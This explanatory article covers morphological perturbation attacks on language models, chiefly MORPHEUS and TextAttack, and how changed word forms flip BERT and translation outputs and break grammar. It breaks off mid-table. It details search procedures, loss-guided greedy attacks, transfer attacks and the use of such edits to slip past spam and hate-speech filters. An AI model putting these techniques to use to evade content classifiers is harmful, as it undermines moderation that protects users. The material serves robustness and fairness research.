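# Morphological word perturbations in adversarial attacks on text and their effect on grammaticality

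## Word forms, text attacks and what makes an attack valid

A morphological word perturbation is a change to the form of a word, such as "film" to "films" or "return" to "returned", that leaves the root of the word alone. Researchers make such changes to find out how easily a language model goes wrong on text that people would still understand. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of a one-line review, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." They tested it on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, after training it further to sort film reviews into positive and negative. BERT labelled the review negative, which is right. When "film" became "films", the label flipped to positive. (The caption to the example gives the labels the other way round, but nobody could take the sentence for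 praise of the film.)

Morris and colleagues designed TFAdjusted, the attack program that found this swap, to replace words with synonyms, but "films" is the plural of "film" rather than a synonym. The new sentence is still grammatical and few readers would notice the edit, although the reviewer's dismissal now applies to several films instead of one. Most changes of word form harm a sentence more than this, and whether the result is still a fair test depends on the tester's requirements.

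### Lemmas, inflection and derivation

A dictionary lists "recommends" under "recommend", the form linguists call the lemma. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the forms a lemma takes in a text "wordforms", so "sing", "sang" and "sung" are three wordforms of one lemma. The Spanish wordform "duermes" (you sleep) has the lemma "dormir" (to sleep).

Inflection changes a word's form to mark tense, person and other grammatical features without making a new word. "Recommend", "recommends", "recommended" and "recommending" are all forms of the lemma "recommend". Derivation makes a new word. For example, adding "-ation" to "recommend" produces "recommendation", which has its own dictionary entry and plural.

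Inflection and derivation also differ in their effect on a word's part of speech, which determines where the word can appear in a sentence. Hockenmaier, in *Natural Language Processing*, divides the English parts of speech into content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs) and function words such as prepositions, determiners and pronouns. Inflection normally keeps the part of speech the same. For example, "recommend" and "recommends" are both verbs. Derivation often changes it, as when the verb "recommend" becomes the noun "recommendation", but not always, since "happy" and "unhappy" are both adjectives.

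Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, use the term morphological substitution for replacing a word with one that differs from it only by inflection or derivation. When they sorted the swaps that synonym attacks make, they found that some replacements were synonyms of the original word as used in the sentence, and others were synonyms of it in a different sense. A swap like "recommends" for "recommend" was hard to place in either group, so they counted morphological substitutions separately.

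### The parts of an attack

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong after getting the original right. The 2026 definition in *Evasion Attacks* also requires the altered input to stay close to the original under some chosen constraint. The attacker targets a trained model and does not change its training data.

Morris and colleagues put this formally. Let F be the model, x an input that F classifies correctly, and x_adv the altered input. A goal function G(F, x_adv) is true if the attack has achieved its aim. Each of the constraints C_1 to C_n compares x with x_adv and is true if the alteration is acceptable in that respect. The attack succeeds when

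G(F, x_adv) is true, and C_i(x, x_adv) is true for every i from 1 to n.

In the film example, x is the original review, F is the BERT classifier, and G is true when the label is anything other than negative. An attack with this goal is "untargeted". A "targeted" attack aims for one particular wrong label, so the two are equivalent when there are only two labels. Attacks on translation systems have other goals, such as changing every word of the output or making a keyword appear in it.

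The other two parts of an attack are the transformation, which generates replacement words, and the search method, which determines which replacements to try and in what order. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software toolkit for running such attacks, breaks 16 published ones down into these four parts. Among the 16, DeepWordBug misspells words, GeneticAttack swaps in synonyms, and MORPHEUS, introduced in *It's Morphin' Time!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020), changes only inflections.

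| Attack | Goal | Transformation | Constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | A wrong label | Insert, delete, swap or substitute characters | Limit on edit distance | Greedy, most important words first |
| GeneticAttack | A wrong label | Swap in a near neighbour of the word | Limits on the share of words changed, on the distance between old and new word, and on how improbable the text becomes | Genetic algorithm |
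| MORPHEUS | The lowest translation score | Change the inflection | None listed | Greedy |

All the toolkit's versions also block the replacement of stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "is". A greedy search makes the best available change at each step. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and combines the more promising ones.

An attack might target the review "I highly recommend it", which a classifier labels positive. In the usual procedure described by Chiang and Lee, the attack first lists candidate replacements for each word, so "recommend" might get "recommends", "recommended" and "recommendation". It then ranks the words, commonly by how much each contributes to the model's decision, and starts with the top one. It puts a candidate into the sentence and checks the constraints. If the sentence passes and the label flips, the attack stops. Otherwise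 it tries other candidates and other words until it runs out.

Attacks are usually summarized by their success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds an example that fools the model and meets the attack's constraints. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, that looser constraints give the attacker more room and so raise the rate. Success rate therefore cannot be used to rank two attacks with different constraints, or two runs of one attack with different settings.

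### Four kinds of constraint

The formal definition does not specify which constraints to apply. For images, a natural constraint is to allow only changes too faint for people to see. This does not work for text, because any change in wording is visible. Morris and colleagues propose four kinds of constraint for text and illustrate each with an altered version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

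The semantics constraint requires the altered text to keep the original's meaning. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" violates it. Testers impose this constraint so that the correct answer stays the same after the text is altered. This usually works, but there are exceptions. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

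A morphological substitution can preserve a sentence's meaning but make it ungrammatical, as the added "s" does in "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" Chiang and Lee require that the altered text contain no grammatical errors that the original lacked. This relative standard is more workable for forum posts and tweets, since the originals often contain errors already.

An overlap constraint limits how far the two texts may differ as strings of characters. For example, "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" differs too much from the original line. One common measure is the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. The distance from "film" to "films" is one. Irregular forms can be further apart ("go" to "went" is four), but an overlap limit will seldom rule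 out a single change of inflection.

Non-suspicion requires that the text not look tampered with. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is grammatical and means roughly what Shakespeare meant, but "gonna" came into use about two centuries after the sonnet was written. This constraint depends heavily on the setting. An error that nobody would notice in a small child's homework might stand out in an academic paper. Suspicion doesn't always harm the attacker, since people who download a pirated document may know that someone has altered it to get past a filter and not care.

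Not every attack aims at all four. Synonym attacks do, but misspelling attacks give up grammaticality, and attacks that paraphrase whole sentences give up overlap. Scoring schemes also leave some out. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses a composite score with components for fooling the classifier, keeping the meaning and staying close to the original text in characters. It has no component for grammar, so an ungrammatical change of word form could score very well.

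Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, add the practical condition that a realistic alteration must survive any cleaning the system does before the model receives the input. For example, a system that first reduced every word to its lemma would undo any change of inflection, so an attack that relied only on inflection would fail.

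### Misspellings, synonyms and word forms

Roth and colleagues list an inflectional change ("run" to "running"), a misspelling ("achieve" to "acheive") and a synonym substitution ("happy" to "joyful") in the same table. These three kinds of edit go wrong in different ways.

A misspelling usually produces a string that is not a word. The attacker counts on the model failing to recognise it while a human reader mentally corrects it. A spellchecker can catch many such edits, but it will normally accept inflected forms such as "recommends" or "returned", because these are English words and any mistake is in how they fit the sentence.

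A synonym swap replaces a word with a different lemma. The best swaps go unnoticed. In one example from the TextAttack paper, changing "perfect performance by the actor" to "spotless performance by the actor" turned a confident positive label into a confident negative one. But a word's synonyms depend on its sense, so a swap can change the meaning. Chiang and Lee give the example "I highly recommend it". WordNet, a lexical database, lists "commend" as a synonym of "recommend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, and "urge" and "advocate" in the sense of pushing for something. An attack that ignores the difference may write "I highly urge it", which no longer reads as a review. Changing a word's form avoids most of this problem because the root stays the same. Tan and colleagues make this argument for their own method, which also keeps replacements within the original part of speech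 so that "duck" the bird cannot turn into a form of "duck" the verb. However, changing a word's form can make the sentence ungrammatical, as in "I highly recommends it" or, worse, "I highly recommendation it".

Papers disagree on how to classify changes of word form. Roth and colleagues group inflectional changes with synonyms, as another predefined list of words with the same base meaning. Chiang and Lee put them in a separate category, which is more useful for judging a test because it distinguishes the two kinds of failure. Many attacks also require a replacement to have the same part of speech as the original. This constraint allows inflections such as "recommend" to "recommends", but rules out derivations that change the part of speech, such as the adjective "ecstatic" to the noun "ecstasy".

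### Measuring similarity with the cosine

Attacks need an automatic way to check meaning, and most use embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that stands for a word, and it reflects the contexts in which the word occurs. The idea behind it is that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. To compare two words, the program takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors v and w:

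cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The dot product v · w multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products. Each length, |v| or |w|, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing by the lengths stops frequent words, which have longer vectors, from seeming similar to everything. The result ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, with 0 for vectors at right angles.

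Jurafsky and Martin illustrate cosine similarity with counts of how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near each of three words in Wikipedia. The vectors are (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". The cosine for "digital" and "information" is their dot product, 12,254,481, divided by the product of their lengths, about 2,371 and 5,188, which gives 0.996. For "cherry" and "information" it is 0.018. Real embeddings typically have between 50 and 1,000 entries, and a program learns them from text, but the comparison works the same way.

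Attacks apply the cosine at two levels. Word embedding similarity compares the old word with the new one. Plain embeddings work poorly for this because opposites such as "fast" and "slow" appear in similar contexts and so get similar vectors. Many attacks therefore use "counter-fitted" vectors, which have been further adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. Sentence encoder similarity compares vectors for whole stretches of text, often just the swapped word and the seven words on either side. At both levels, the attack rejects a replacement whose cosine falls below a threshold.

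Neither measure includes a separate test for grammar. A word's nearest neighbour in an embedding is often another form of the same word. For example, in one set of vectors that Jurafsky and Martin cite, the nearest neighbour of "frog" is "frogs", ahead of "toad".

### Why people run these tests

Some testers want to know how someone could get past a filter. Automatic classifiers screen for spam, hate speech and misinformation, so the people who write them have a motive to look for wordings that avoid detection. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) cites a hate-speech classifier whose accuracy under attack was only 13.1%. Other testers want to know whether a system serves people who do not write standard English. Tan and colleagues built MORPHEUS for this purpose. They note that two-thirds of the world's English speakers, more than 700 million people, speak it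 as a second language, and that these speakers, like speakers of many dialects, often vary in their use of inflections. In a filter test, grammar matters as much as it would to the attacker. Someone disguising a plagiarised essay needs grammatical sentences, but a spammer may not. A fairness test needs errors that real speakers make, so a grammar checker would remove the sentences the tester wants to try.

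Recent evidence supports the fairness concern in general but gives less support to the idea that inflection is the main problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate Chinese users' requests into English at set levels of fluency, and gave a sample of 5,000 versions to 34 models. A one-point rise on a four-point fluency scale was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality on a five-point scale, depending on the aspect of fluency. By comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. Content and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) mattered more than grammar, and in pairs of requests with similar meaning, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. These are averages over machine-made imitations of learner English, so they do not rule out that a particular wrong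 ending makes a model fail on a particular sentence, which is the kind of failure an attack searches for. Errors in real writing also rarely occur alone. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) found that second-language English and typing errors together lowered performance more than either did alone, so a test that changes only inflections may understate the loss in performance these writers face.

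## Generating the changed forms and searching among them

MORPHEUS looks for the combination of inflections that most harms a model's output on a given sentence. Tan and colleagues describe the result as a worst case of inflectional variation for that particular model. The program has to list the forms that each word could take, then choose among them without trying every combination. They write the aim as

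x' = arg max over x_c of L(y, f(x_c))

Here f is the model, y is the correct answer, and x_c is any version of the sentence x with changed inflections. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to y. This loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 1.20 when p is 0.3. The formula has no term for grammaticality, so only the way MORPHEUS generates the forms limits x_c.

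### From a word to its candidate forms

Tan and colleagues open their paper with the question "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?", which a question-answering model correctly answered with "2018". MORPHEUS splits the question into words and tags each word's part of speech. It can change only nouns, verbs and adjectives, so "when", "the" and "to" stay as they are. For each word it can change, it finds the lemma ("schedule" for "scheduled") and lists the lemma's inflected forms.

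Both steps rely on LemmInflect, a Python library for English. It looks words up in a dictionary derived from the SPECIALIST Lexicon of the US National Institutes of Health. If a word is missing from the dictionary, a neural network picks a spelling rule. For example, the made-up verb "xxwatch" gets the past tense "xxwatched". Attacks on other languages need a different source of forms.

The library labels each form with a tag from the Penn Treebank, a widely used set of fine-grained grammatical tags for English. For "watch", LemmInflect's *The Inflection API* lists these:

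| Tag | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|
| NN | Singular noun | watch |
| NNS | Plural noun | watches, watch |
| VB | Base form of the verb | watch |
| VBP | Present tense, except third person singular | watch |
| VBZ | Present tense, third person singular | watches |
| VBD | Past tense | watched |
| VBG | Form in "-ing" | watching |

MORPHEUS then keeps only the forms that have the same universal part of speech as the original word. Universal tags are coarser and designed to work across languages, and all five verb tags in the table fall under VERB. For "watch", four spellings remain if the word is a verb in the sentence (watch, watches, watched, watching) and two if it is a noun.

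This limit keeps "duck" the bird from turning into a verb, but it does less to keep the sentence grammatical. "Return" and "returned" are both verbs, so the limit allows "scheduled to returned". It also depends on the tagger, since a noun mislabelled as a verb will get verb endings. LemmInflect lists only inflections, so derivations are never candidates.

MORPHEUS shuffles the list of forms before trying them. Tan and colleagues added this step to get more varied examples for retraining models, and it did not affect the attack's ability to cause errors. Because of the shuffling, two runs can produce different altered sentences unless the tester fixes the random seed.

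### Choosing one form for each word

The search is greedy and goes through the sentence one word at a time. In the example, MORPHEUS replaces "is" with each of its other forms in turn, sends each version of the question to the model and records the loss. If any form raises the loss above its current level, the program keeps the one that raises it most. Otherwise it keeps the original word. The program then moves to the next eligible word, leaving the earlier changes in place.

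For this question, the search ended with "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", which changed three words and kept "suspended" and "team". The model now predicted that the passage contained no answer.

Tan and colleagues also tried a parallel version, which tests each eligible word against the otherwise unchanged sentence and then inserts all the most damaging forms at once. The tests are independent, so with enough hardware they can run at the same time, which in theory speeds up the search by a factor equal to the number of eligible words. But the parallel version misses forms that do harm only in combination with another change. On SpanBERT, a variant of BERT that learns by filling in hidden stretches of text, the sequential search lowered the score on answerable questions from 88.52 to 69.47, while the parallel search lowered it only to 74.38. On a translation model, the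 two searches lowered the score from 43.16 to 20.57 and 20.85 respectively. Someone testing a translation system could therefore use the faster version with little loss of effectiveness.

The sequential search can also miss a more damaging combination of changes, because a choice early in the sentence may rule it out and the program never undoes that choice. To reduce this problem, MORPHEUS makes a second pass over the reversed sentence if the first has not made the model fail completely. Two passes still cover only a small part of the possibilities. The model's score under attack is therefore an upper limit on its true worst-case score, and a model that does not fail under the attack may still fail on an untried combination.

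MORPHEUS stops early if it finds a version of the sentence on which the model scores zero on the task's metric. This saves queries and avoids further edits to the sentence.

### Why the search follows the loss

For question answering, the usual measures are exact match and F1. Exact match is 1 if the model's answer is identical to the correct one and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words by taking the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave). Tan and colleagues report their results in F1, but they warn against using either measure to guide the search, because both stay at 1 for most candidate forms and drop suddenly for a few.

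Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9. One change of inflection lowers this to 0.6, and a second lowers it to 0.3, at which point a wrong answer becomes the most probable. After the first change the model's answer is still correct, so F1 is still 1 and a search guided by F1 would have no basis for keeping the change. The loss, however, has already risen from 0.11 to 0.51, so a search guided by the loss keeps the first change and can then find the second.

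Computing the loss requires the model's logits, the raw scores it assigns to possible outputs before turning them into probabilities. Tan and colleagues call MORPHEUS a black-box attack because it does not need the model's parameters or gradients, but a service that returns only text does not supply logits. The program can then use a task score instead, provided that the score responds to small changes. For translation, Tan and colleagues used BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how far the output shares short word sequences with a human reference translation. A changed ending often alters a few words of the output, so BLEU changes slightly where F1 would stay the same. They got comparable results with chrF, which compares character sequences.

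### The number of queries

If a sentence has eight eligible words, each with four forms including the original, an exhaustive search would have to check 4^8 = 65,536 versions of the sentence. A greedy pass tries the three other forms of each word, which takes 8 × 3 = 24 queries, plus one for the original sentence. A second pass adds up to 24 more.

The number of combinations grows much faster with text length than the number of greedy trials. With sixteen eligible words, one greedy pass takes 48 trials, while there are more than four billion combinations. Each English word needs few trials because it usually has fewer than five inflections, as Tan and colleagues note. Regular nouns have only two. The verb "be" is the main exception, with eight forms.

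Even so, at 24 trials per question, a single pass over 100,000 questions would take 2.4 million queries. Tan and colleagues considered MORPHEUS far too slow to run on a whole training set, so they sampled inflections at random when they retrained models on altered text.

### Results on the models of 2020

Tan and colleagues tested question answering on SQuAD, a collection of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. The model must pick out the part of the passage that answers each question. Every question in version 1.1 has an answer in its passage, while version 2.0 adds 50,000 questions that have none, which the model must recognise. They tested translation on 3,003 English sentences with French reference translations.

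They compared MORPHEUS with a random baseline, which gives each eligible word a randomly chosen inflection. Because the models start from different scores, they also report the relative decrease:

d_r = (original score − score under attack) / original score

The percentages are relative decreases. For SpanBERT, the decrease is (88.52 − 69.47) / 88.52, or 21.5%. The question-answering rows below give F1 on the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0, and the translation rows give BLEU.

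| Model | Training data | Original | Random forms | MORPHEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe-BiDAF | SQuAD 1.1 | 78.67 | 74.00 (5.9%) | 53.94 (31.4%) |
| ELMo-BiDAF | SQuAD 1.1 | 80.90 | 76.81 (5.1%) | 62.17 (23.2%) |
| BERT | SQuAD 1.1 | 93.14 | 90.90 (2.4%) | 82.79 (11.1%) |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD 1.1 | 91.88 | 91.61 (0.3%) | 82.86 (9.8%) |
| BERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 81.19 | 74.13 (8.7%) | 57.47 (29.2%) |
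| SpanBERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 88.52 | 84.88 (4.1%) | 69.47 (21.5%) |
| ConvS2S | English–French | 40.83 | 27.72 (32.1%) | 17.31 (57.6%) |
| Transformer-big | English–French | 43.16 | 30.41 (29.5%) | 20.57 (52.3%) |

(For Transformer-big under MORPHEUS, the paper prints a decrease of 56.25%, but its own formula and scores give 52.3%.)

The random baseline shows how much of the damage comes from the search. For SpanBERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, random forms lowered the score by 3.6 points and MORPHEUS lowered it by 19.1, so the model handled typical changes of inflection fairly well but carefully chosen ones badly. For Transformer-big, random forms lowered the score by 12.8 points and MORPHEUS by 22.6, so more than half the damage needed no search. That is more worrying for ordinary users, whose mistakes aren't chosen to suit a particular model. The comparison is a little rough because the random baseline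 draws a new form for every eligible word, while MORPHEUS leaves a word alone if no other form raises the loss.

The translation figures probably overstate the number of real errors, because a change of inflection can alter a sentence's meaning while the reference translation still matches the original. In one of the paper's examples, "children pose" is changed to give "Intersex child posing ethical dilemma". A system that correctly translated "child" into a French singular would score lower against a reference that has the plural. Tan and colleagues do not separate such losses from those caused by mistranslation, and such losses also affect the random baseline.

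But some of the failures were unmistakable. Transformer-big returned the "Intersex child" sentence in English, untranslated. It did the same for about 1.4% of the test set, and ConvS2S, a translation model built on convolutional networks, did so for 3%. Tan and colleagues say this is probably because both systems use one vocabulary of word pieces for English and French. In another case, MORPHEUS changed "struck" to "strikes" and "Fox News" to "Foxes News" in a report about an air strike in Syria, and Transformer-big produced a French sentence about Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

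GloVe-BiDAF, which gives each wordform the same vector in every sentence, was the weakest of the question-answering models. ELMo-BiDAF has the same basic design but uses vectors that depend on context, and it lost less performance. BERT and SpanBERT lost even less when given the same training data. Tan and colleagues suggest that pretraining exposes these models to inflections in a wider range of contexts, and that training BERT to guess hidden words may help it cope with small local changes. They did not test either explanation.

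The MORPHEUS paper compares the inflections in the altered SQuAD questions with those in the originals. The largest differences were in singular nouns, plural nouns and "-ing" verbs. Plural nouns and "-ing" verbs are uncommon in the original questions. The paper conjectures that MORPHEUS succeeds by putting inflections into contexts where they rarely appeared in the training data.

In a follow-up paper, *Mind Your Inflections!*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) ran the attack against a standard-sized BERT on MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy fell from 83.44% to 58.70%. On English–German translation, Transformer-big fell from 29.13 to 14.71 BLEU, a relative decrease of 49.5%, close to the French result. BERT's score on answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions fell from 74.58 to 61.37, a relative decrease of 17.7%, compared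 with 29.2% in the first paper. The first paper's BERT started from a higher score (81.19), so a figure for "BERT" applies to one trained copy and may not hold for another.

### The bias toward "no answer"

Training on SQuAD 2.0 made the models much more fragile than training on SQuAD 1.1. On the same answerable questions, BERT lost 11.1% of its score when trained on version 1.1 and 29.2% when trained on version 2.0. SpanBERT lost 9.8% and 21.5%, respectively. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias toward predicting "no answer" when a question contains inflectional errors, as in the example of the suspended team.

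The scores over all SQuAD 2.0 questions, including the unanswerable ones, fit this explanation. On this full set, BERT lost 17.5% and SpanBERT 16.5%, much less than on the answerable questions alone. A model that tends toward "no answer" will be right more often when there is none, so including the unanswerable questions makes the overall loss smaller. The overall scores also suggest that BERT and SpanBERT are about equally robust, although BERT does considerably worse on the answerable questions.

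Tan and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. A model trained on version 1.1 divides its whole internal space among possible answers, so a small shift in the input usually stays within the region of the right one. A model trained on version 2.0 must also represent "no answer", which shrinks those regions and may fill the gaps between them. A slightly altered question is then more likely to land in a gap. They left this idea to later work.

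Version 2.0 is closer to real use, where some questions have no answer in the text. If a person wrote "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", the model would tell them that the information is missing when it is in the passage.

### Lifting the part-of-speech limit

When Tan and colleagues let MORPHEUS use forms from any part of speech, the models lost about another 10% of their original scores. The researchers do not count this as further evidence of fragility, because these changes are more likely to alter the question's meaning and expected answer, and a model that changes its answer for that reason has not made a mistake. Removing the part-of-speech limit therefore produces a larger drop that is harder to interpret.

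### Reusing examples on another model

Attackers often cannot query their target freely, so they may prepare examples on a model of their own and hope that these transfer to the target. Tan and colleagues gave other models the altered questions that MORPHEUS had found for one model. The table below compares some of the results with the random baseline and a direct attack on the same target, again in F1 on answerable questions.

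| Target | Source of the examples | Original | Random forms | Transferred | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SQuAD 1.1 | GloVe-BiDAF | 93.14 | 90.90 | 89.67 | 82.79 |
| BERT, SQuAD 2.0 | GloVe-BiDAF | 81.19 | 74.13 | 72.21 | 57.47 |
| SpanBERT, SQuAD 2.0 | GloVe-BiDAF | 88.52 | 84.88 | 81.95 | 69.47 |
| SpanBERT, SQuAD 2.0 | SpanBERT, SQuAD 1.1 | 88.52 | 84.88 | 77.89 | 69.47 |

Examples from GloVe-BiDAF did only slightly more harm than random forms. They lowered the score of BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 by about 9 points, compared with 7 for random forms. Transfer worked better between the two versions of SpanBERT, though it still fell well short of a direct attack. Tan and colleagues suggest that each model divides up the space of answers slightly differently, so a change that moves one model's answer across a boundary may leave another's correct. Finding the worst case for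 a particular model therefore requires running the search on that model. A fixed set of altered sentences reused for every new system will give a result nearer to the random baseline.

### Worst cases and typical errors

MORPHEUS picks the errors that hurt the target model, which may not be the errors that L2 speakers make. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation and acknowledge that it produced some unrealistic sentences, although the people they asked thought a human could have written most of the sentences in a sample. A model's low score under MORPHEUS shows that damaging inflections exist for it, and the random baseline gives a rough idea of how easily someone might produce one by accident, but neither measures how often real users do so.

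Some newer tests imitate typical errors instead of searching. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* used Trans-EnV, a tool that rewrites standard English prompts as second-language English with the same meaning. The paper ran each benchmark on four versions of the text: the original, the rewrite, and each of these with typing errors. This design estimates an average loss for a simulated group of writers and needs only one query per version.

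A user of a large language model writes an instruction as well as supplying the text to translate, and either can contain errors. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) put errors into the instruction. These mainly made the models worse at following it, so they added unwanted text or produced off-target translations, while core translation quality held up surprisingly well. MORPHEUS altered the source sentence, so its BLEU losses from 2020 do not predict the effect of a badly written instruction.

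### The TextAttack version

Many testers will encounter MORPHEUS through TextAttack, whose August 2026 release still includes it as a recipe for attacking translation and other text-to-text models. The recipe uses the same idea and source of word forms as the published algorithm, but its search differs in ways that affect the results.

The original MORPHEUS goes through the sentence word by word, but the recipe uses TextAttack's general greedy search, which tries every form of every remaining word, keeps the best change and repeats with the words that are left. For the sentence with eight eligible words, the first step takes 24 trials, the next 21, then 18, and so on down to 3, or up to 108 in total. This lets the program begin with the most damaging word, wherever it is in the sentence. However, it accepts the best available change at each step even if that change doesn't make the translation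 worse. Unless it reaches its goal first, it continues until it has changed every word it can, and it returns the last version rather than the most damaging one. Its output may therefore contain more errors than the attack needed.

By default, TextAttack counts the attack as successful only when the sentence's BLEU score is practically zero, so cutting the score in half is a failure. BLEU multiplies together the shares of matching sequences of one, two, three and four words, and the code applies no smoothing, so the score drops to practically zero once the output has no four-word sequence in common with the reference. This can happen to a reasonable translation that uses different words, especially if the sentence is short, so testers should read the successful examples before they report a success rate.

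The component that generates the forms uses only LemmInflect's dictionary, not its spelling rules, so it does not change slang or new product names. It does treat names as nouns, which allows changes like "Foxes News". The recipe also blocks stopwords, so it cannot change "is" to "are", the first edit in the example about the suspended team.

At some point, the tagger that TextAttack relies on began to return universal tags such as NOUN, while the inflection code still expected the finer Penn Treebank tags. According to a comment in the TextAttack code, the lookup then failed every time and the component silently returned no candidates for ordinary words. The current code accepts both kinds of tag. With an affected version, the attack has almost nothing to try, so the model looks robust. Users can check for this fault before a long run by confirming that the component offers "returns", "returned"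 and "returning" for the verb "return".

TextAttack's recipe can't change stopwords or change the same word twice. It has no other constraints, so it doesn't check grammar or sentence similarity. That suits a fairness test, but a tester who needs grammatical sentences has to add a grammar check, which will reject a large share of the recipe's output.

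## Why a changed word form usually breaks the sentence

English words have few inflected forms, and the rest of the sentence often allows only one of them. After "she has", for example, the verb "give" must be "given". An attack that changes only one word therefore often produces a grammatical error, even when the replacement is a real form of the same word.

### What determines a word's form

The most familiar rule is subject-verb agreement. In the present tense, an English verb takes "-s" after "he", "she", "it" or a singular noun, and has no ending otherwise. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) contrasts the correct "the cat leaps" with the incorrect "the cat leap". In the past tense, the rule applies only to "was" and "were".

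The subject and verb can be far apart. In "The list of banned players is long", changing "list" to "lists" creates an error four words later. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark that tests how language models handle rare words, includes some agreement tests in which the subject and verb are adjacent and others in which several words separate them.

A verb's form also depends on the word that introduces it. "To" and modal verbs such as "can" and "must" require the base form ("to know"). "Have" requires the past participle ("has given"). "Be" takes either the "-ing" form ("is giving") or the past participle, which makes the clause passive ("is given").

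Nouns mainly have to agree in number. "A" and "this" require a singular noun, "two" and "these" require a plural, and "the" allows either. Two rules can apply to the same noun. *Contextualization of Morphological Inflection* (2019) gives an example about two cats sitting, where the numeral and the verb both require "cats". *LongTail-Swap* usually cuts each test sentence short after the last word that marks agreement, so that a test of determiners does not also test verbs.

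Finally, each position in a sentence accepts only certain parts of speech, and derivational changes often break this rule. For example, "a firm recommendation" cannot become "a firm recommend" because the phrase needs a noun.

Morris and colleagues found many such errors in 3,115 texts altered by two synonym attacks, GeneticAttack and TextFooler. They counted errors before and after each attack with LanguageTool, an open-source, mainly rule-based grammar checker.

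| Rule | Example from an altered text | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base form after "to" | "to knew" | 2 | 123 |
| Base form after "can't" and similar verbs | "can't compares" | 25 | 328 |
| No "-s" on a verb after "they" | "they does" | 7 | 78 |
| No "-ing" form straight after a pronoun | "we wanting" | 3 | 112 |
| No plural after "a" | "a grates" | 20 | 294 |
| A verb after a pronoun and a modal | "we can appreciative" | 4 | 46 |

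Errors under these six rules rose from 61 to 981. Morris and colleagues listed only the types of error that had become at least ten times as common, so the increase across all error types was smaller. Some of the errors come from swapping in a different word, so we can't use these counts to work out what share of word-form changes were ungrammatical.

The checker's labels can also miss the underlying problem. One review began "A grating, emaciated flick", which the attack changed to "A grates, lanky flick". LanguageTool flagged "A grates" for having a plural after "a", but the underlying problem is that "grating" was an adjective describing the film and "grates" cannot be one.

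### The suspended team, word by word

MORPHEUS turned the question about the suspended team into "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?"

The first change replaces "is" with "are". The subject, "team", follows the verb because the sentence is a question. American English normally treats "team" as singular, so "are" is an error there. British English also allows a plural verb with a collective noun, as in "the team are training", so a British reader could accept this change.

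The second change, "scheduled" to "schedule", is wrong in both varieties. The original has a passive verb, "is scheduled", with the subject between the two words, and the base form "schedule" cannot follow "be" in this way. Reading "schedule" as a noun, as in "team schedule", doesn't make the altered question grammatical either. "When is the suspended team schedule to return?" would be grammatical as a question about a timetable, but the altered question has "are", which doesn't go with "schedule" because the noun doesn't refer to a group of people. The last word of the altered question also rules out the noun reading.

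That last word is the third change. "To" requires the base form "return", so "to returned" is an error on any reading.

In another example from Tan and colleagues, "Who upon arriving gave the original viking settlers a common identity?" became "Who upon arrive give the original viking settler a common identities?" "Upon" requires "arriving", "who" normally takes "gives" in the present tense, and "a" rules out "identities". Only the change to "settler" is grammatical, because "the" allows either number, but it makes the question about one settler.

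In the news report about an air strike, "warplanes strikes" breaks subject-verb agreement, while "warplanes strike" would have been fine. "Foxes" in "Foxes News" is a correctly formed plural, but the name is "Fox News".

Seven of the nine changes in these three sentences are errors in both British and American standard English. Tan and colleagues chose the sentences as illustrations, so this is not an estimate of the error rate across the attack's whole output. They acknowledge that the sentences are "not perfectly grammatical" but consider them plausible for L2 speakers and speakers of certain dialects, where some of these forms are regular.

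### The five forms of "give"

The table below shows each of the five forms of the verb "give" in five common positions. "Original" marks the form used in the unchanged sentence, and "Yes" marks a replacement that is also grammatical.

| Position | give | gives | gave | giving | given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to __ | original | no | no | no | no |
| she has __ | no | no | no | no | original |
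| she is __ | no | no | no | original | yes |
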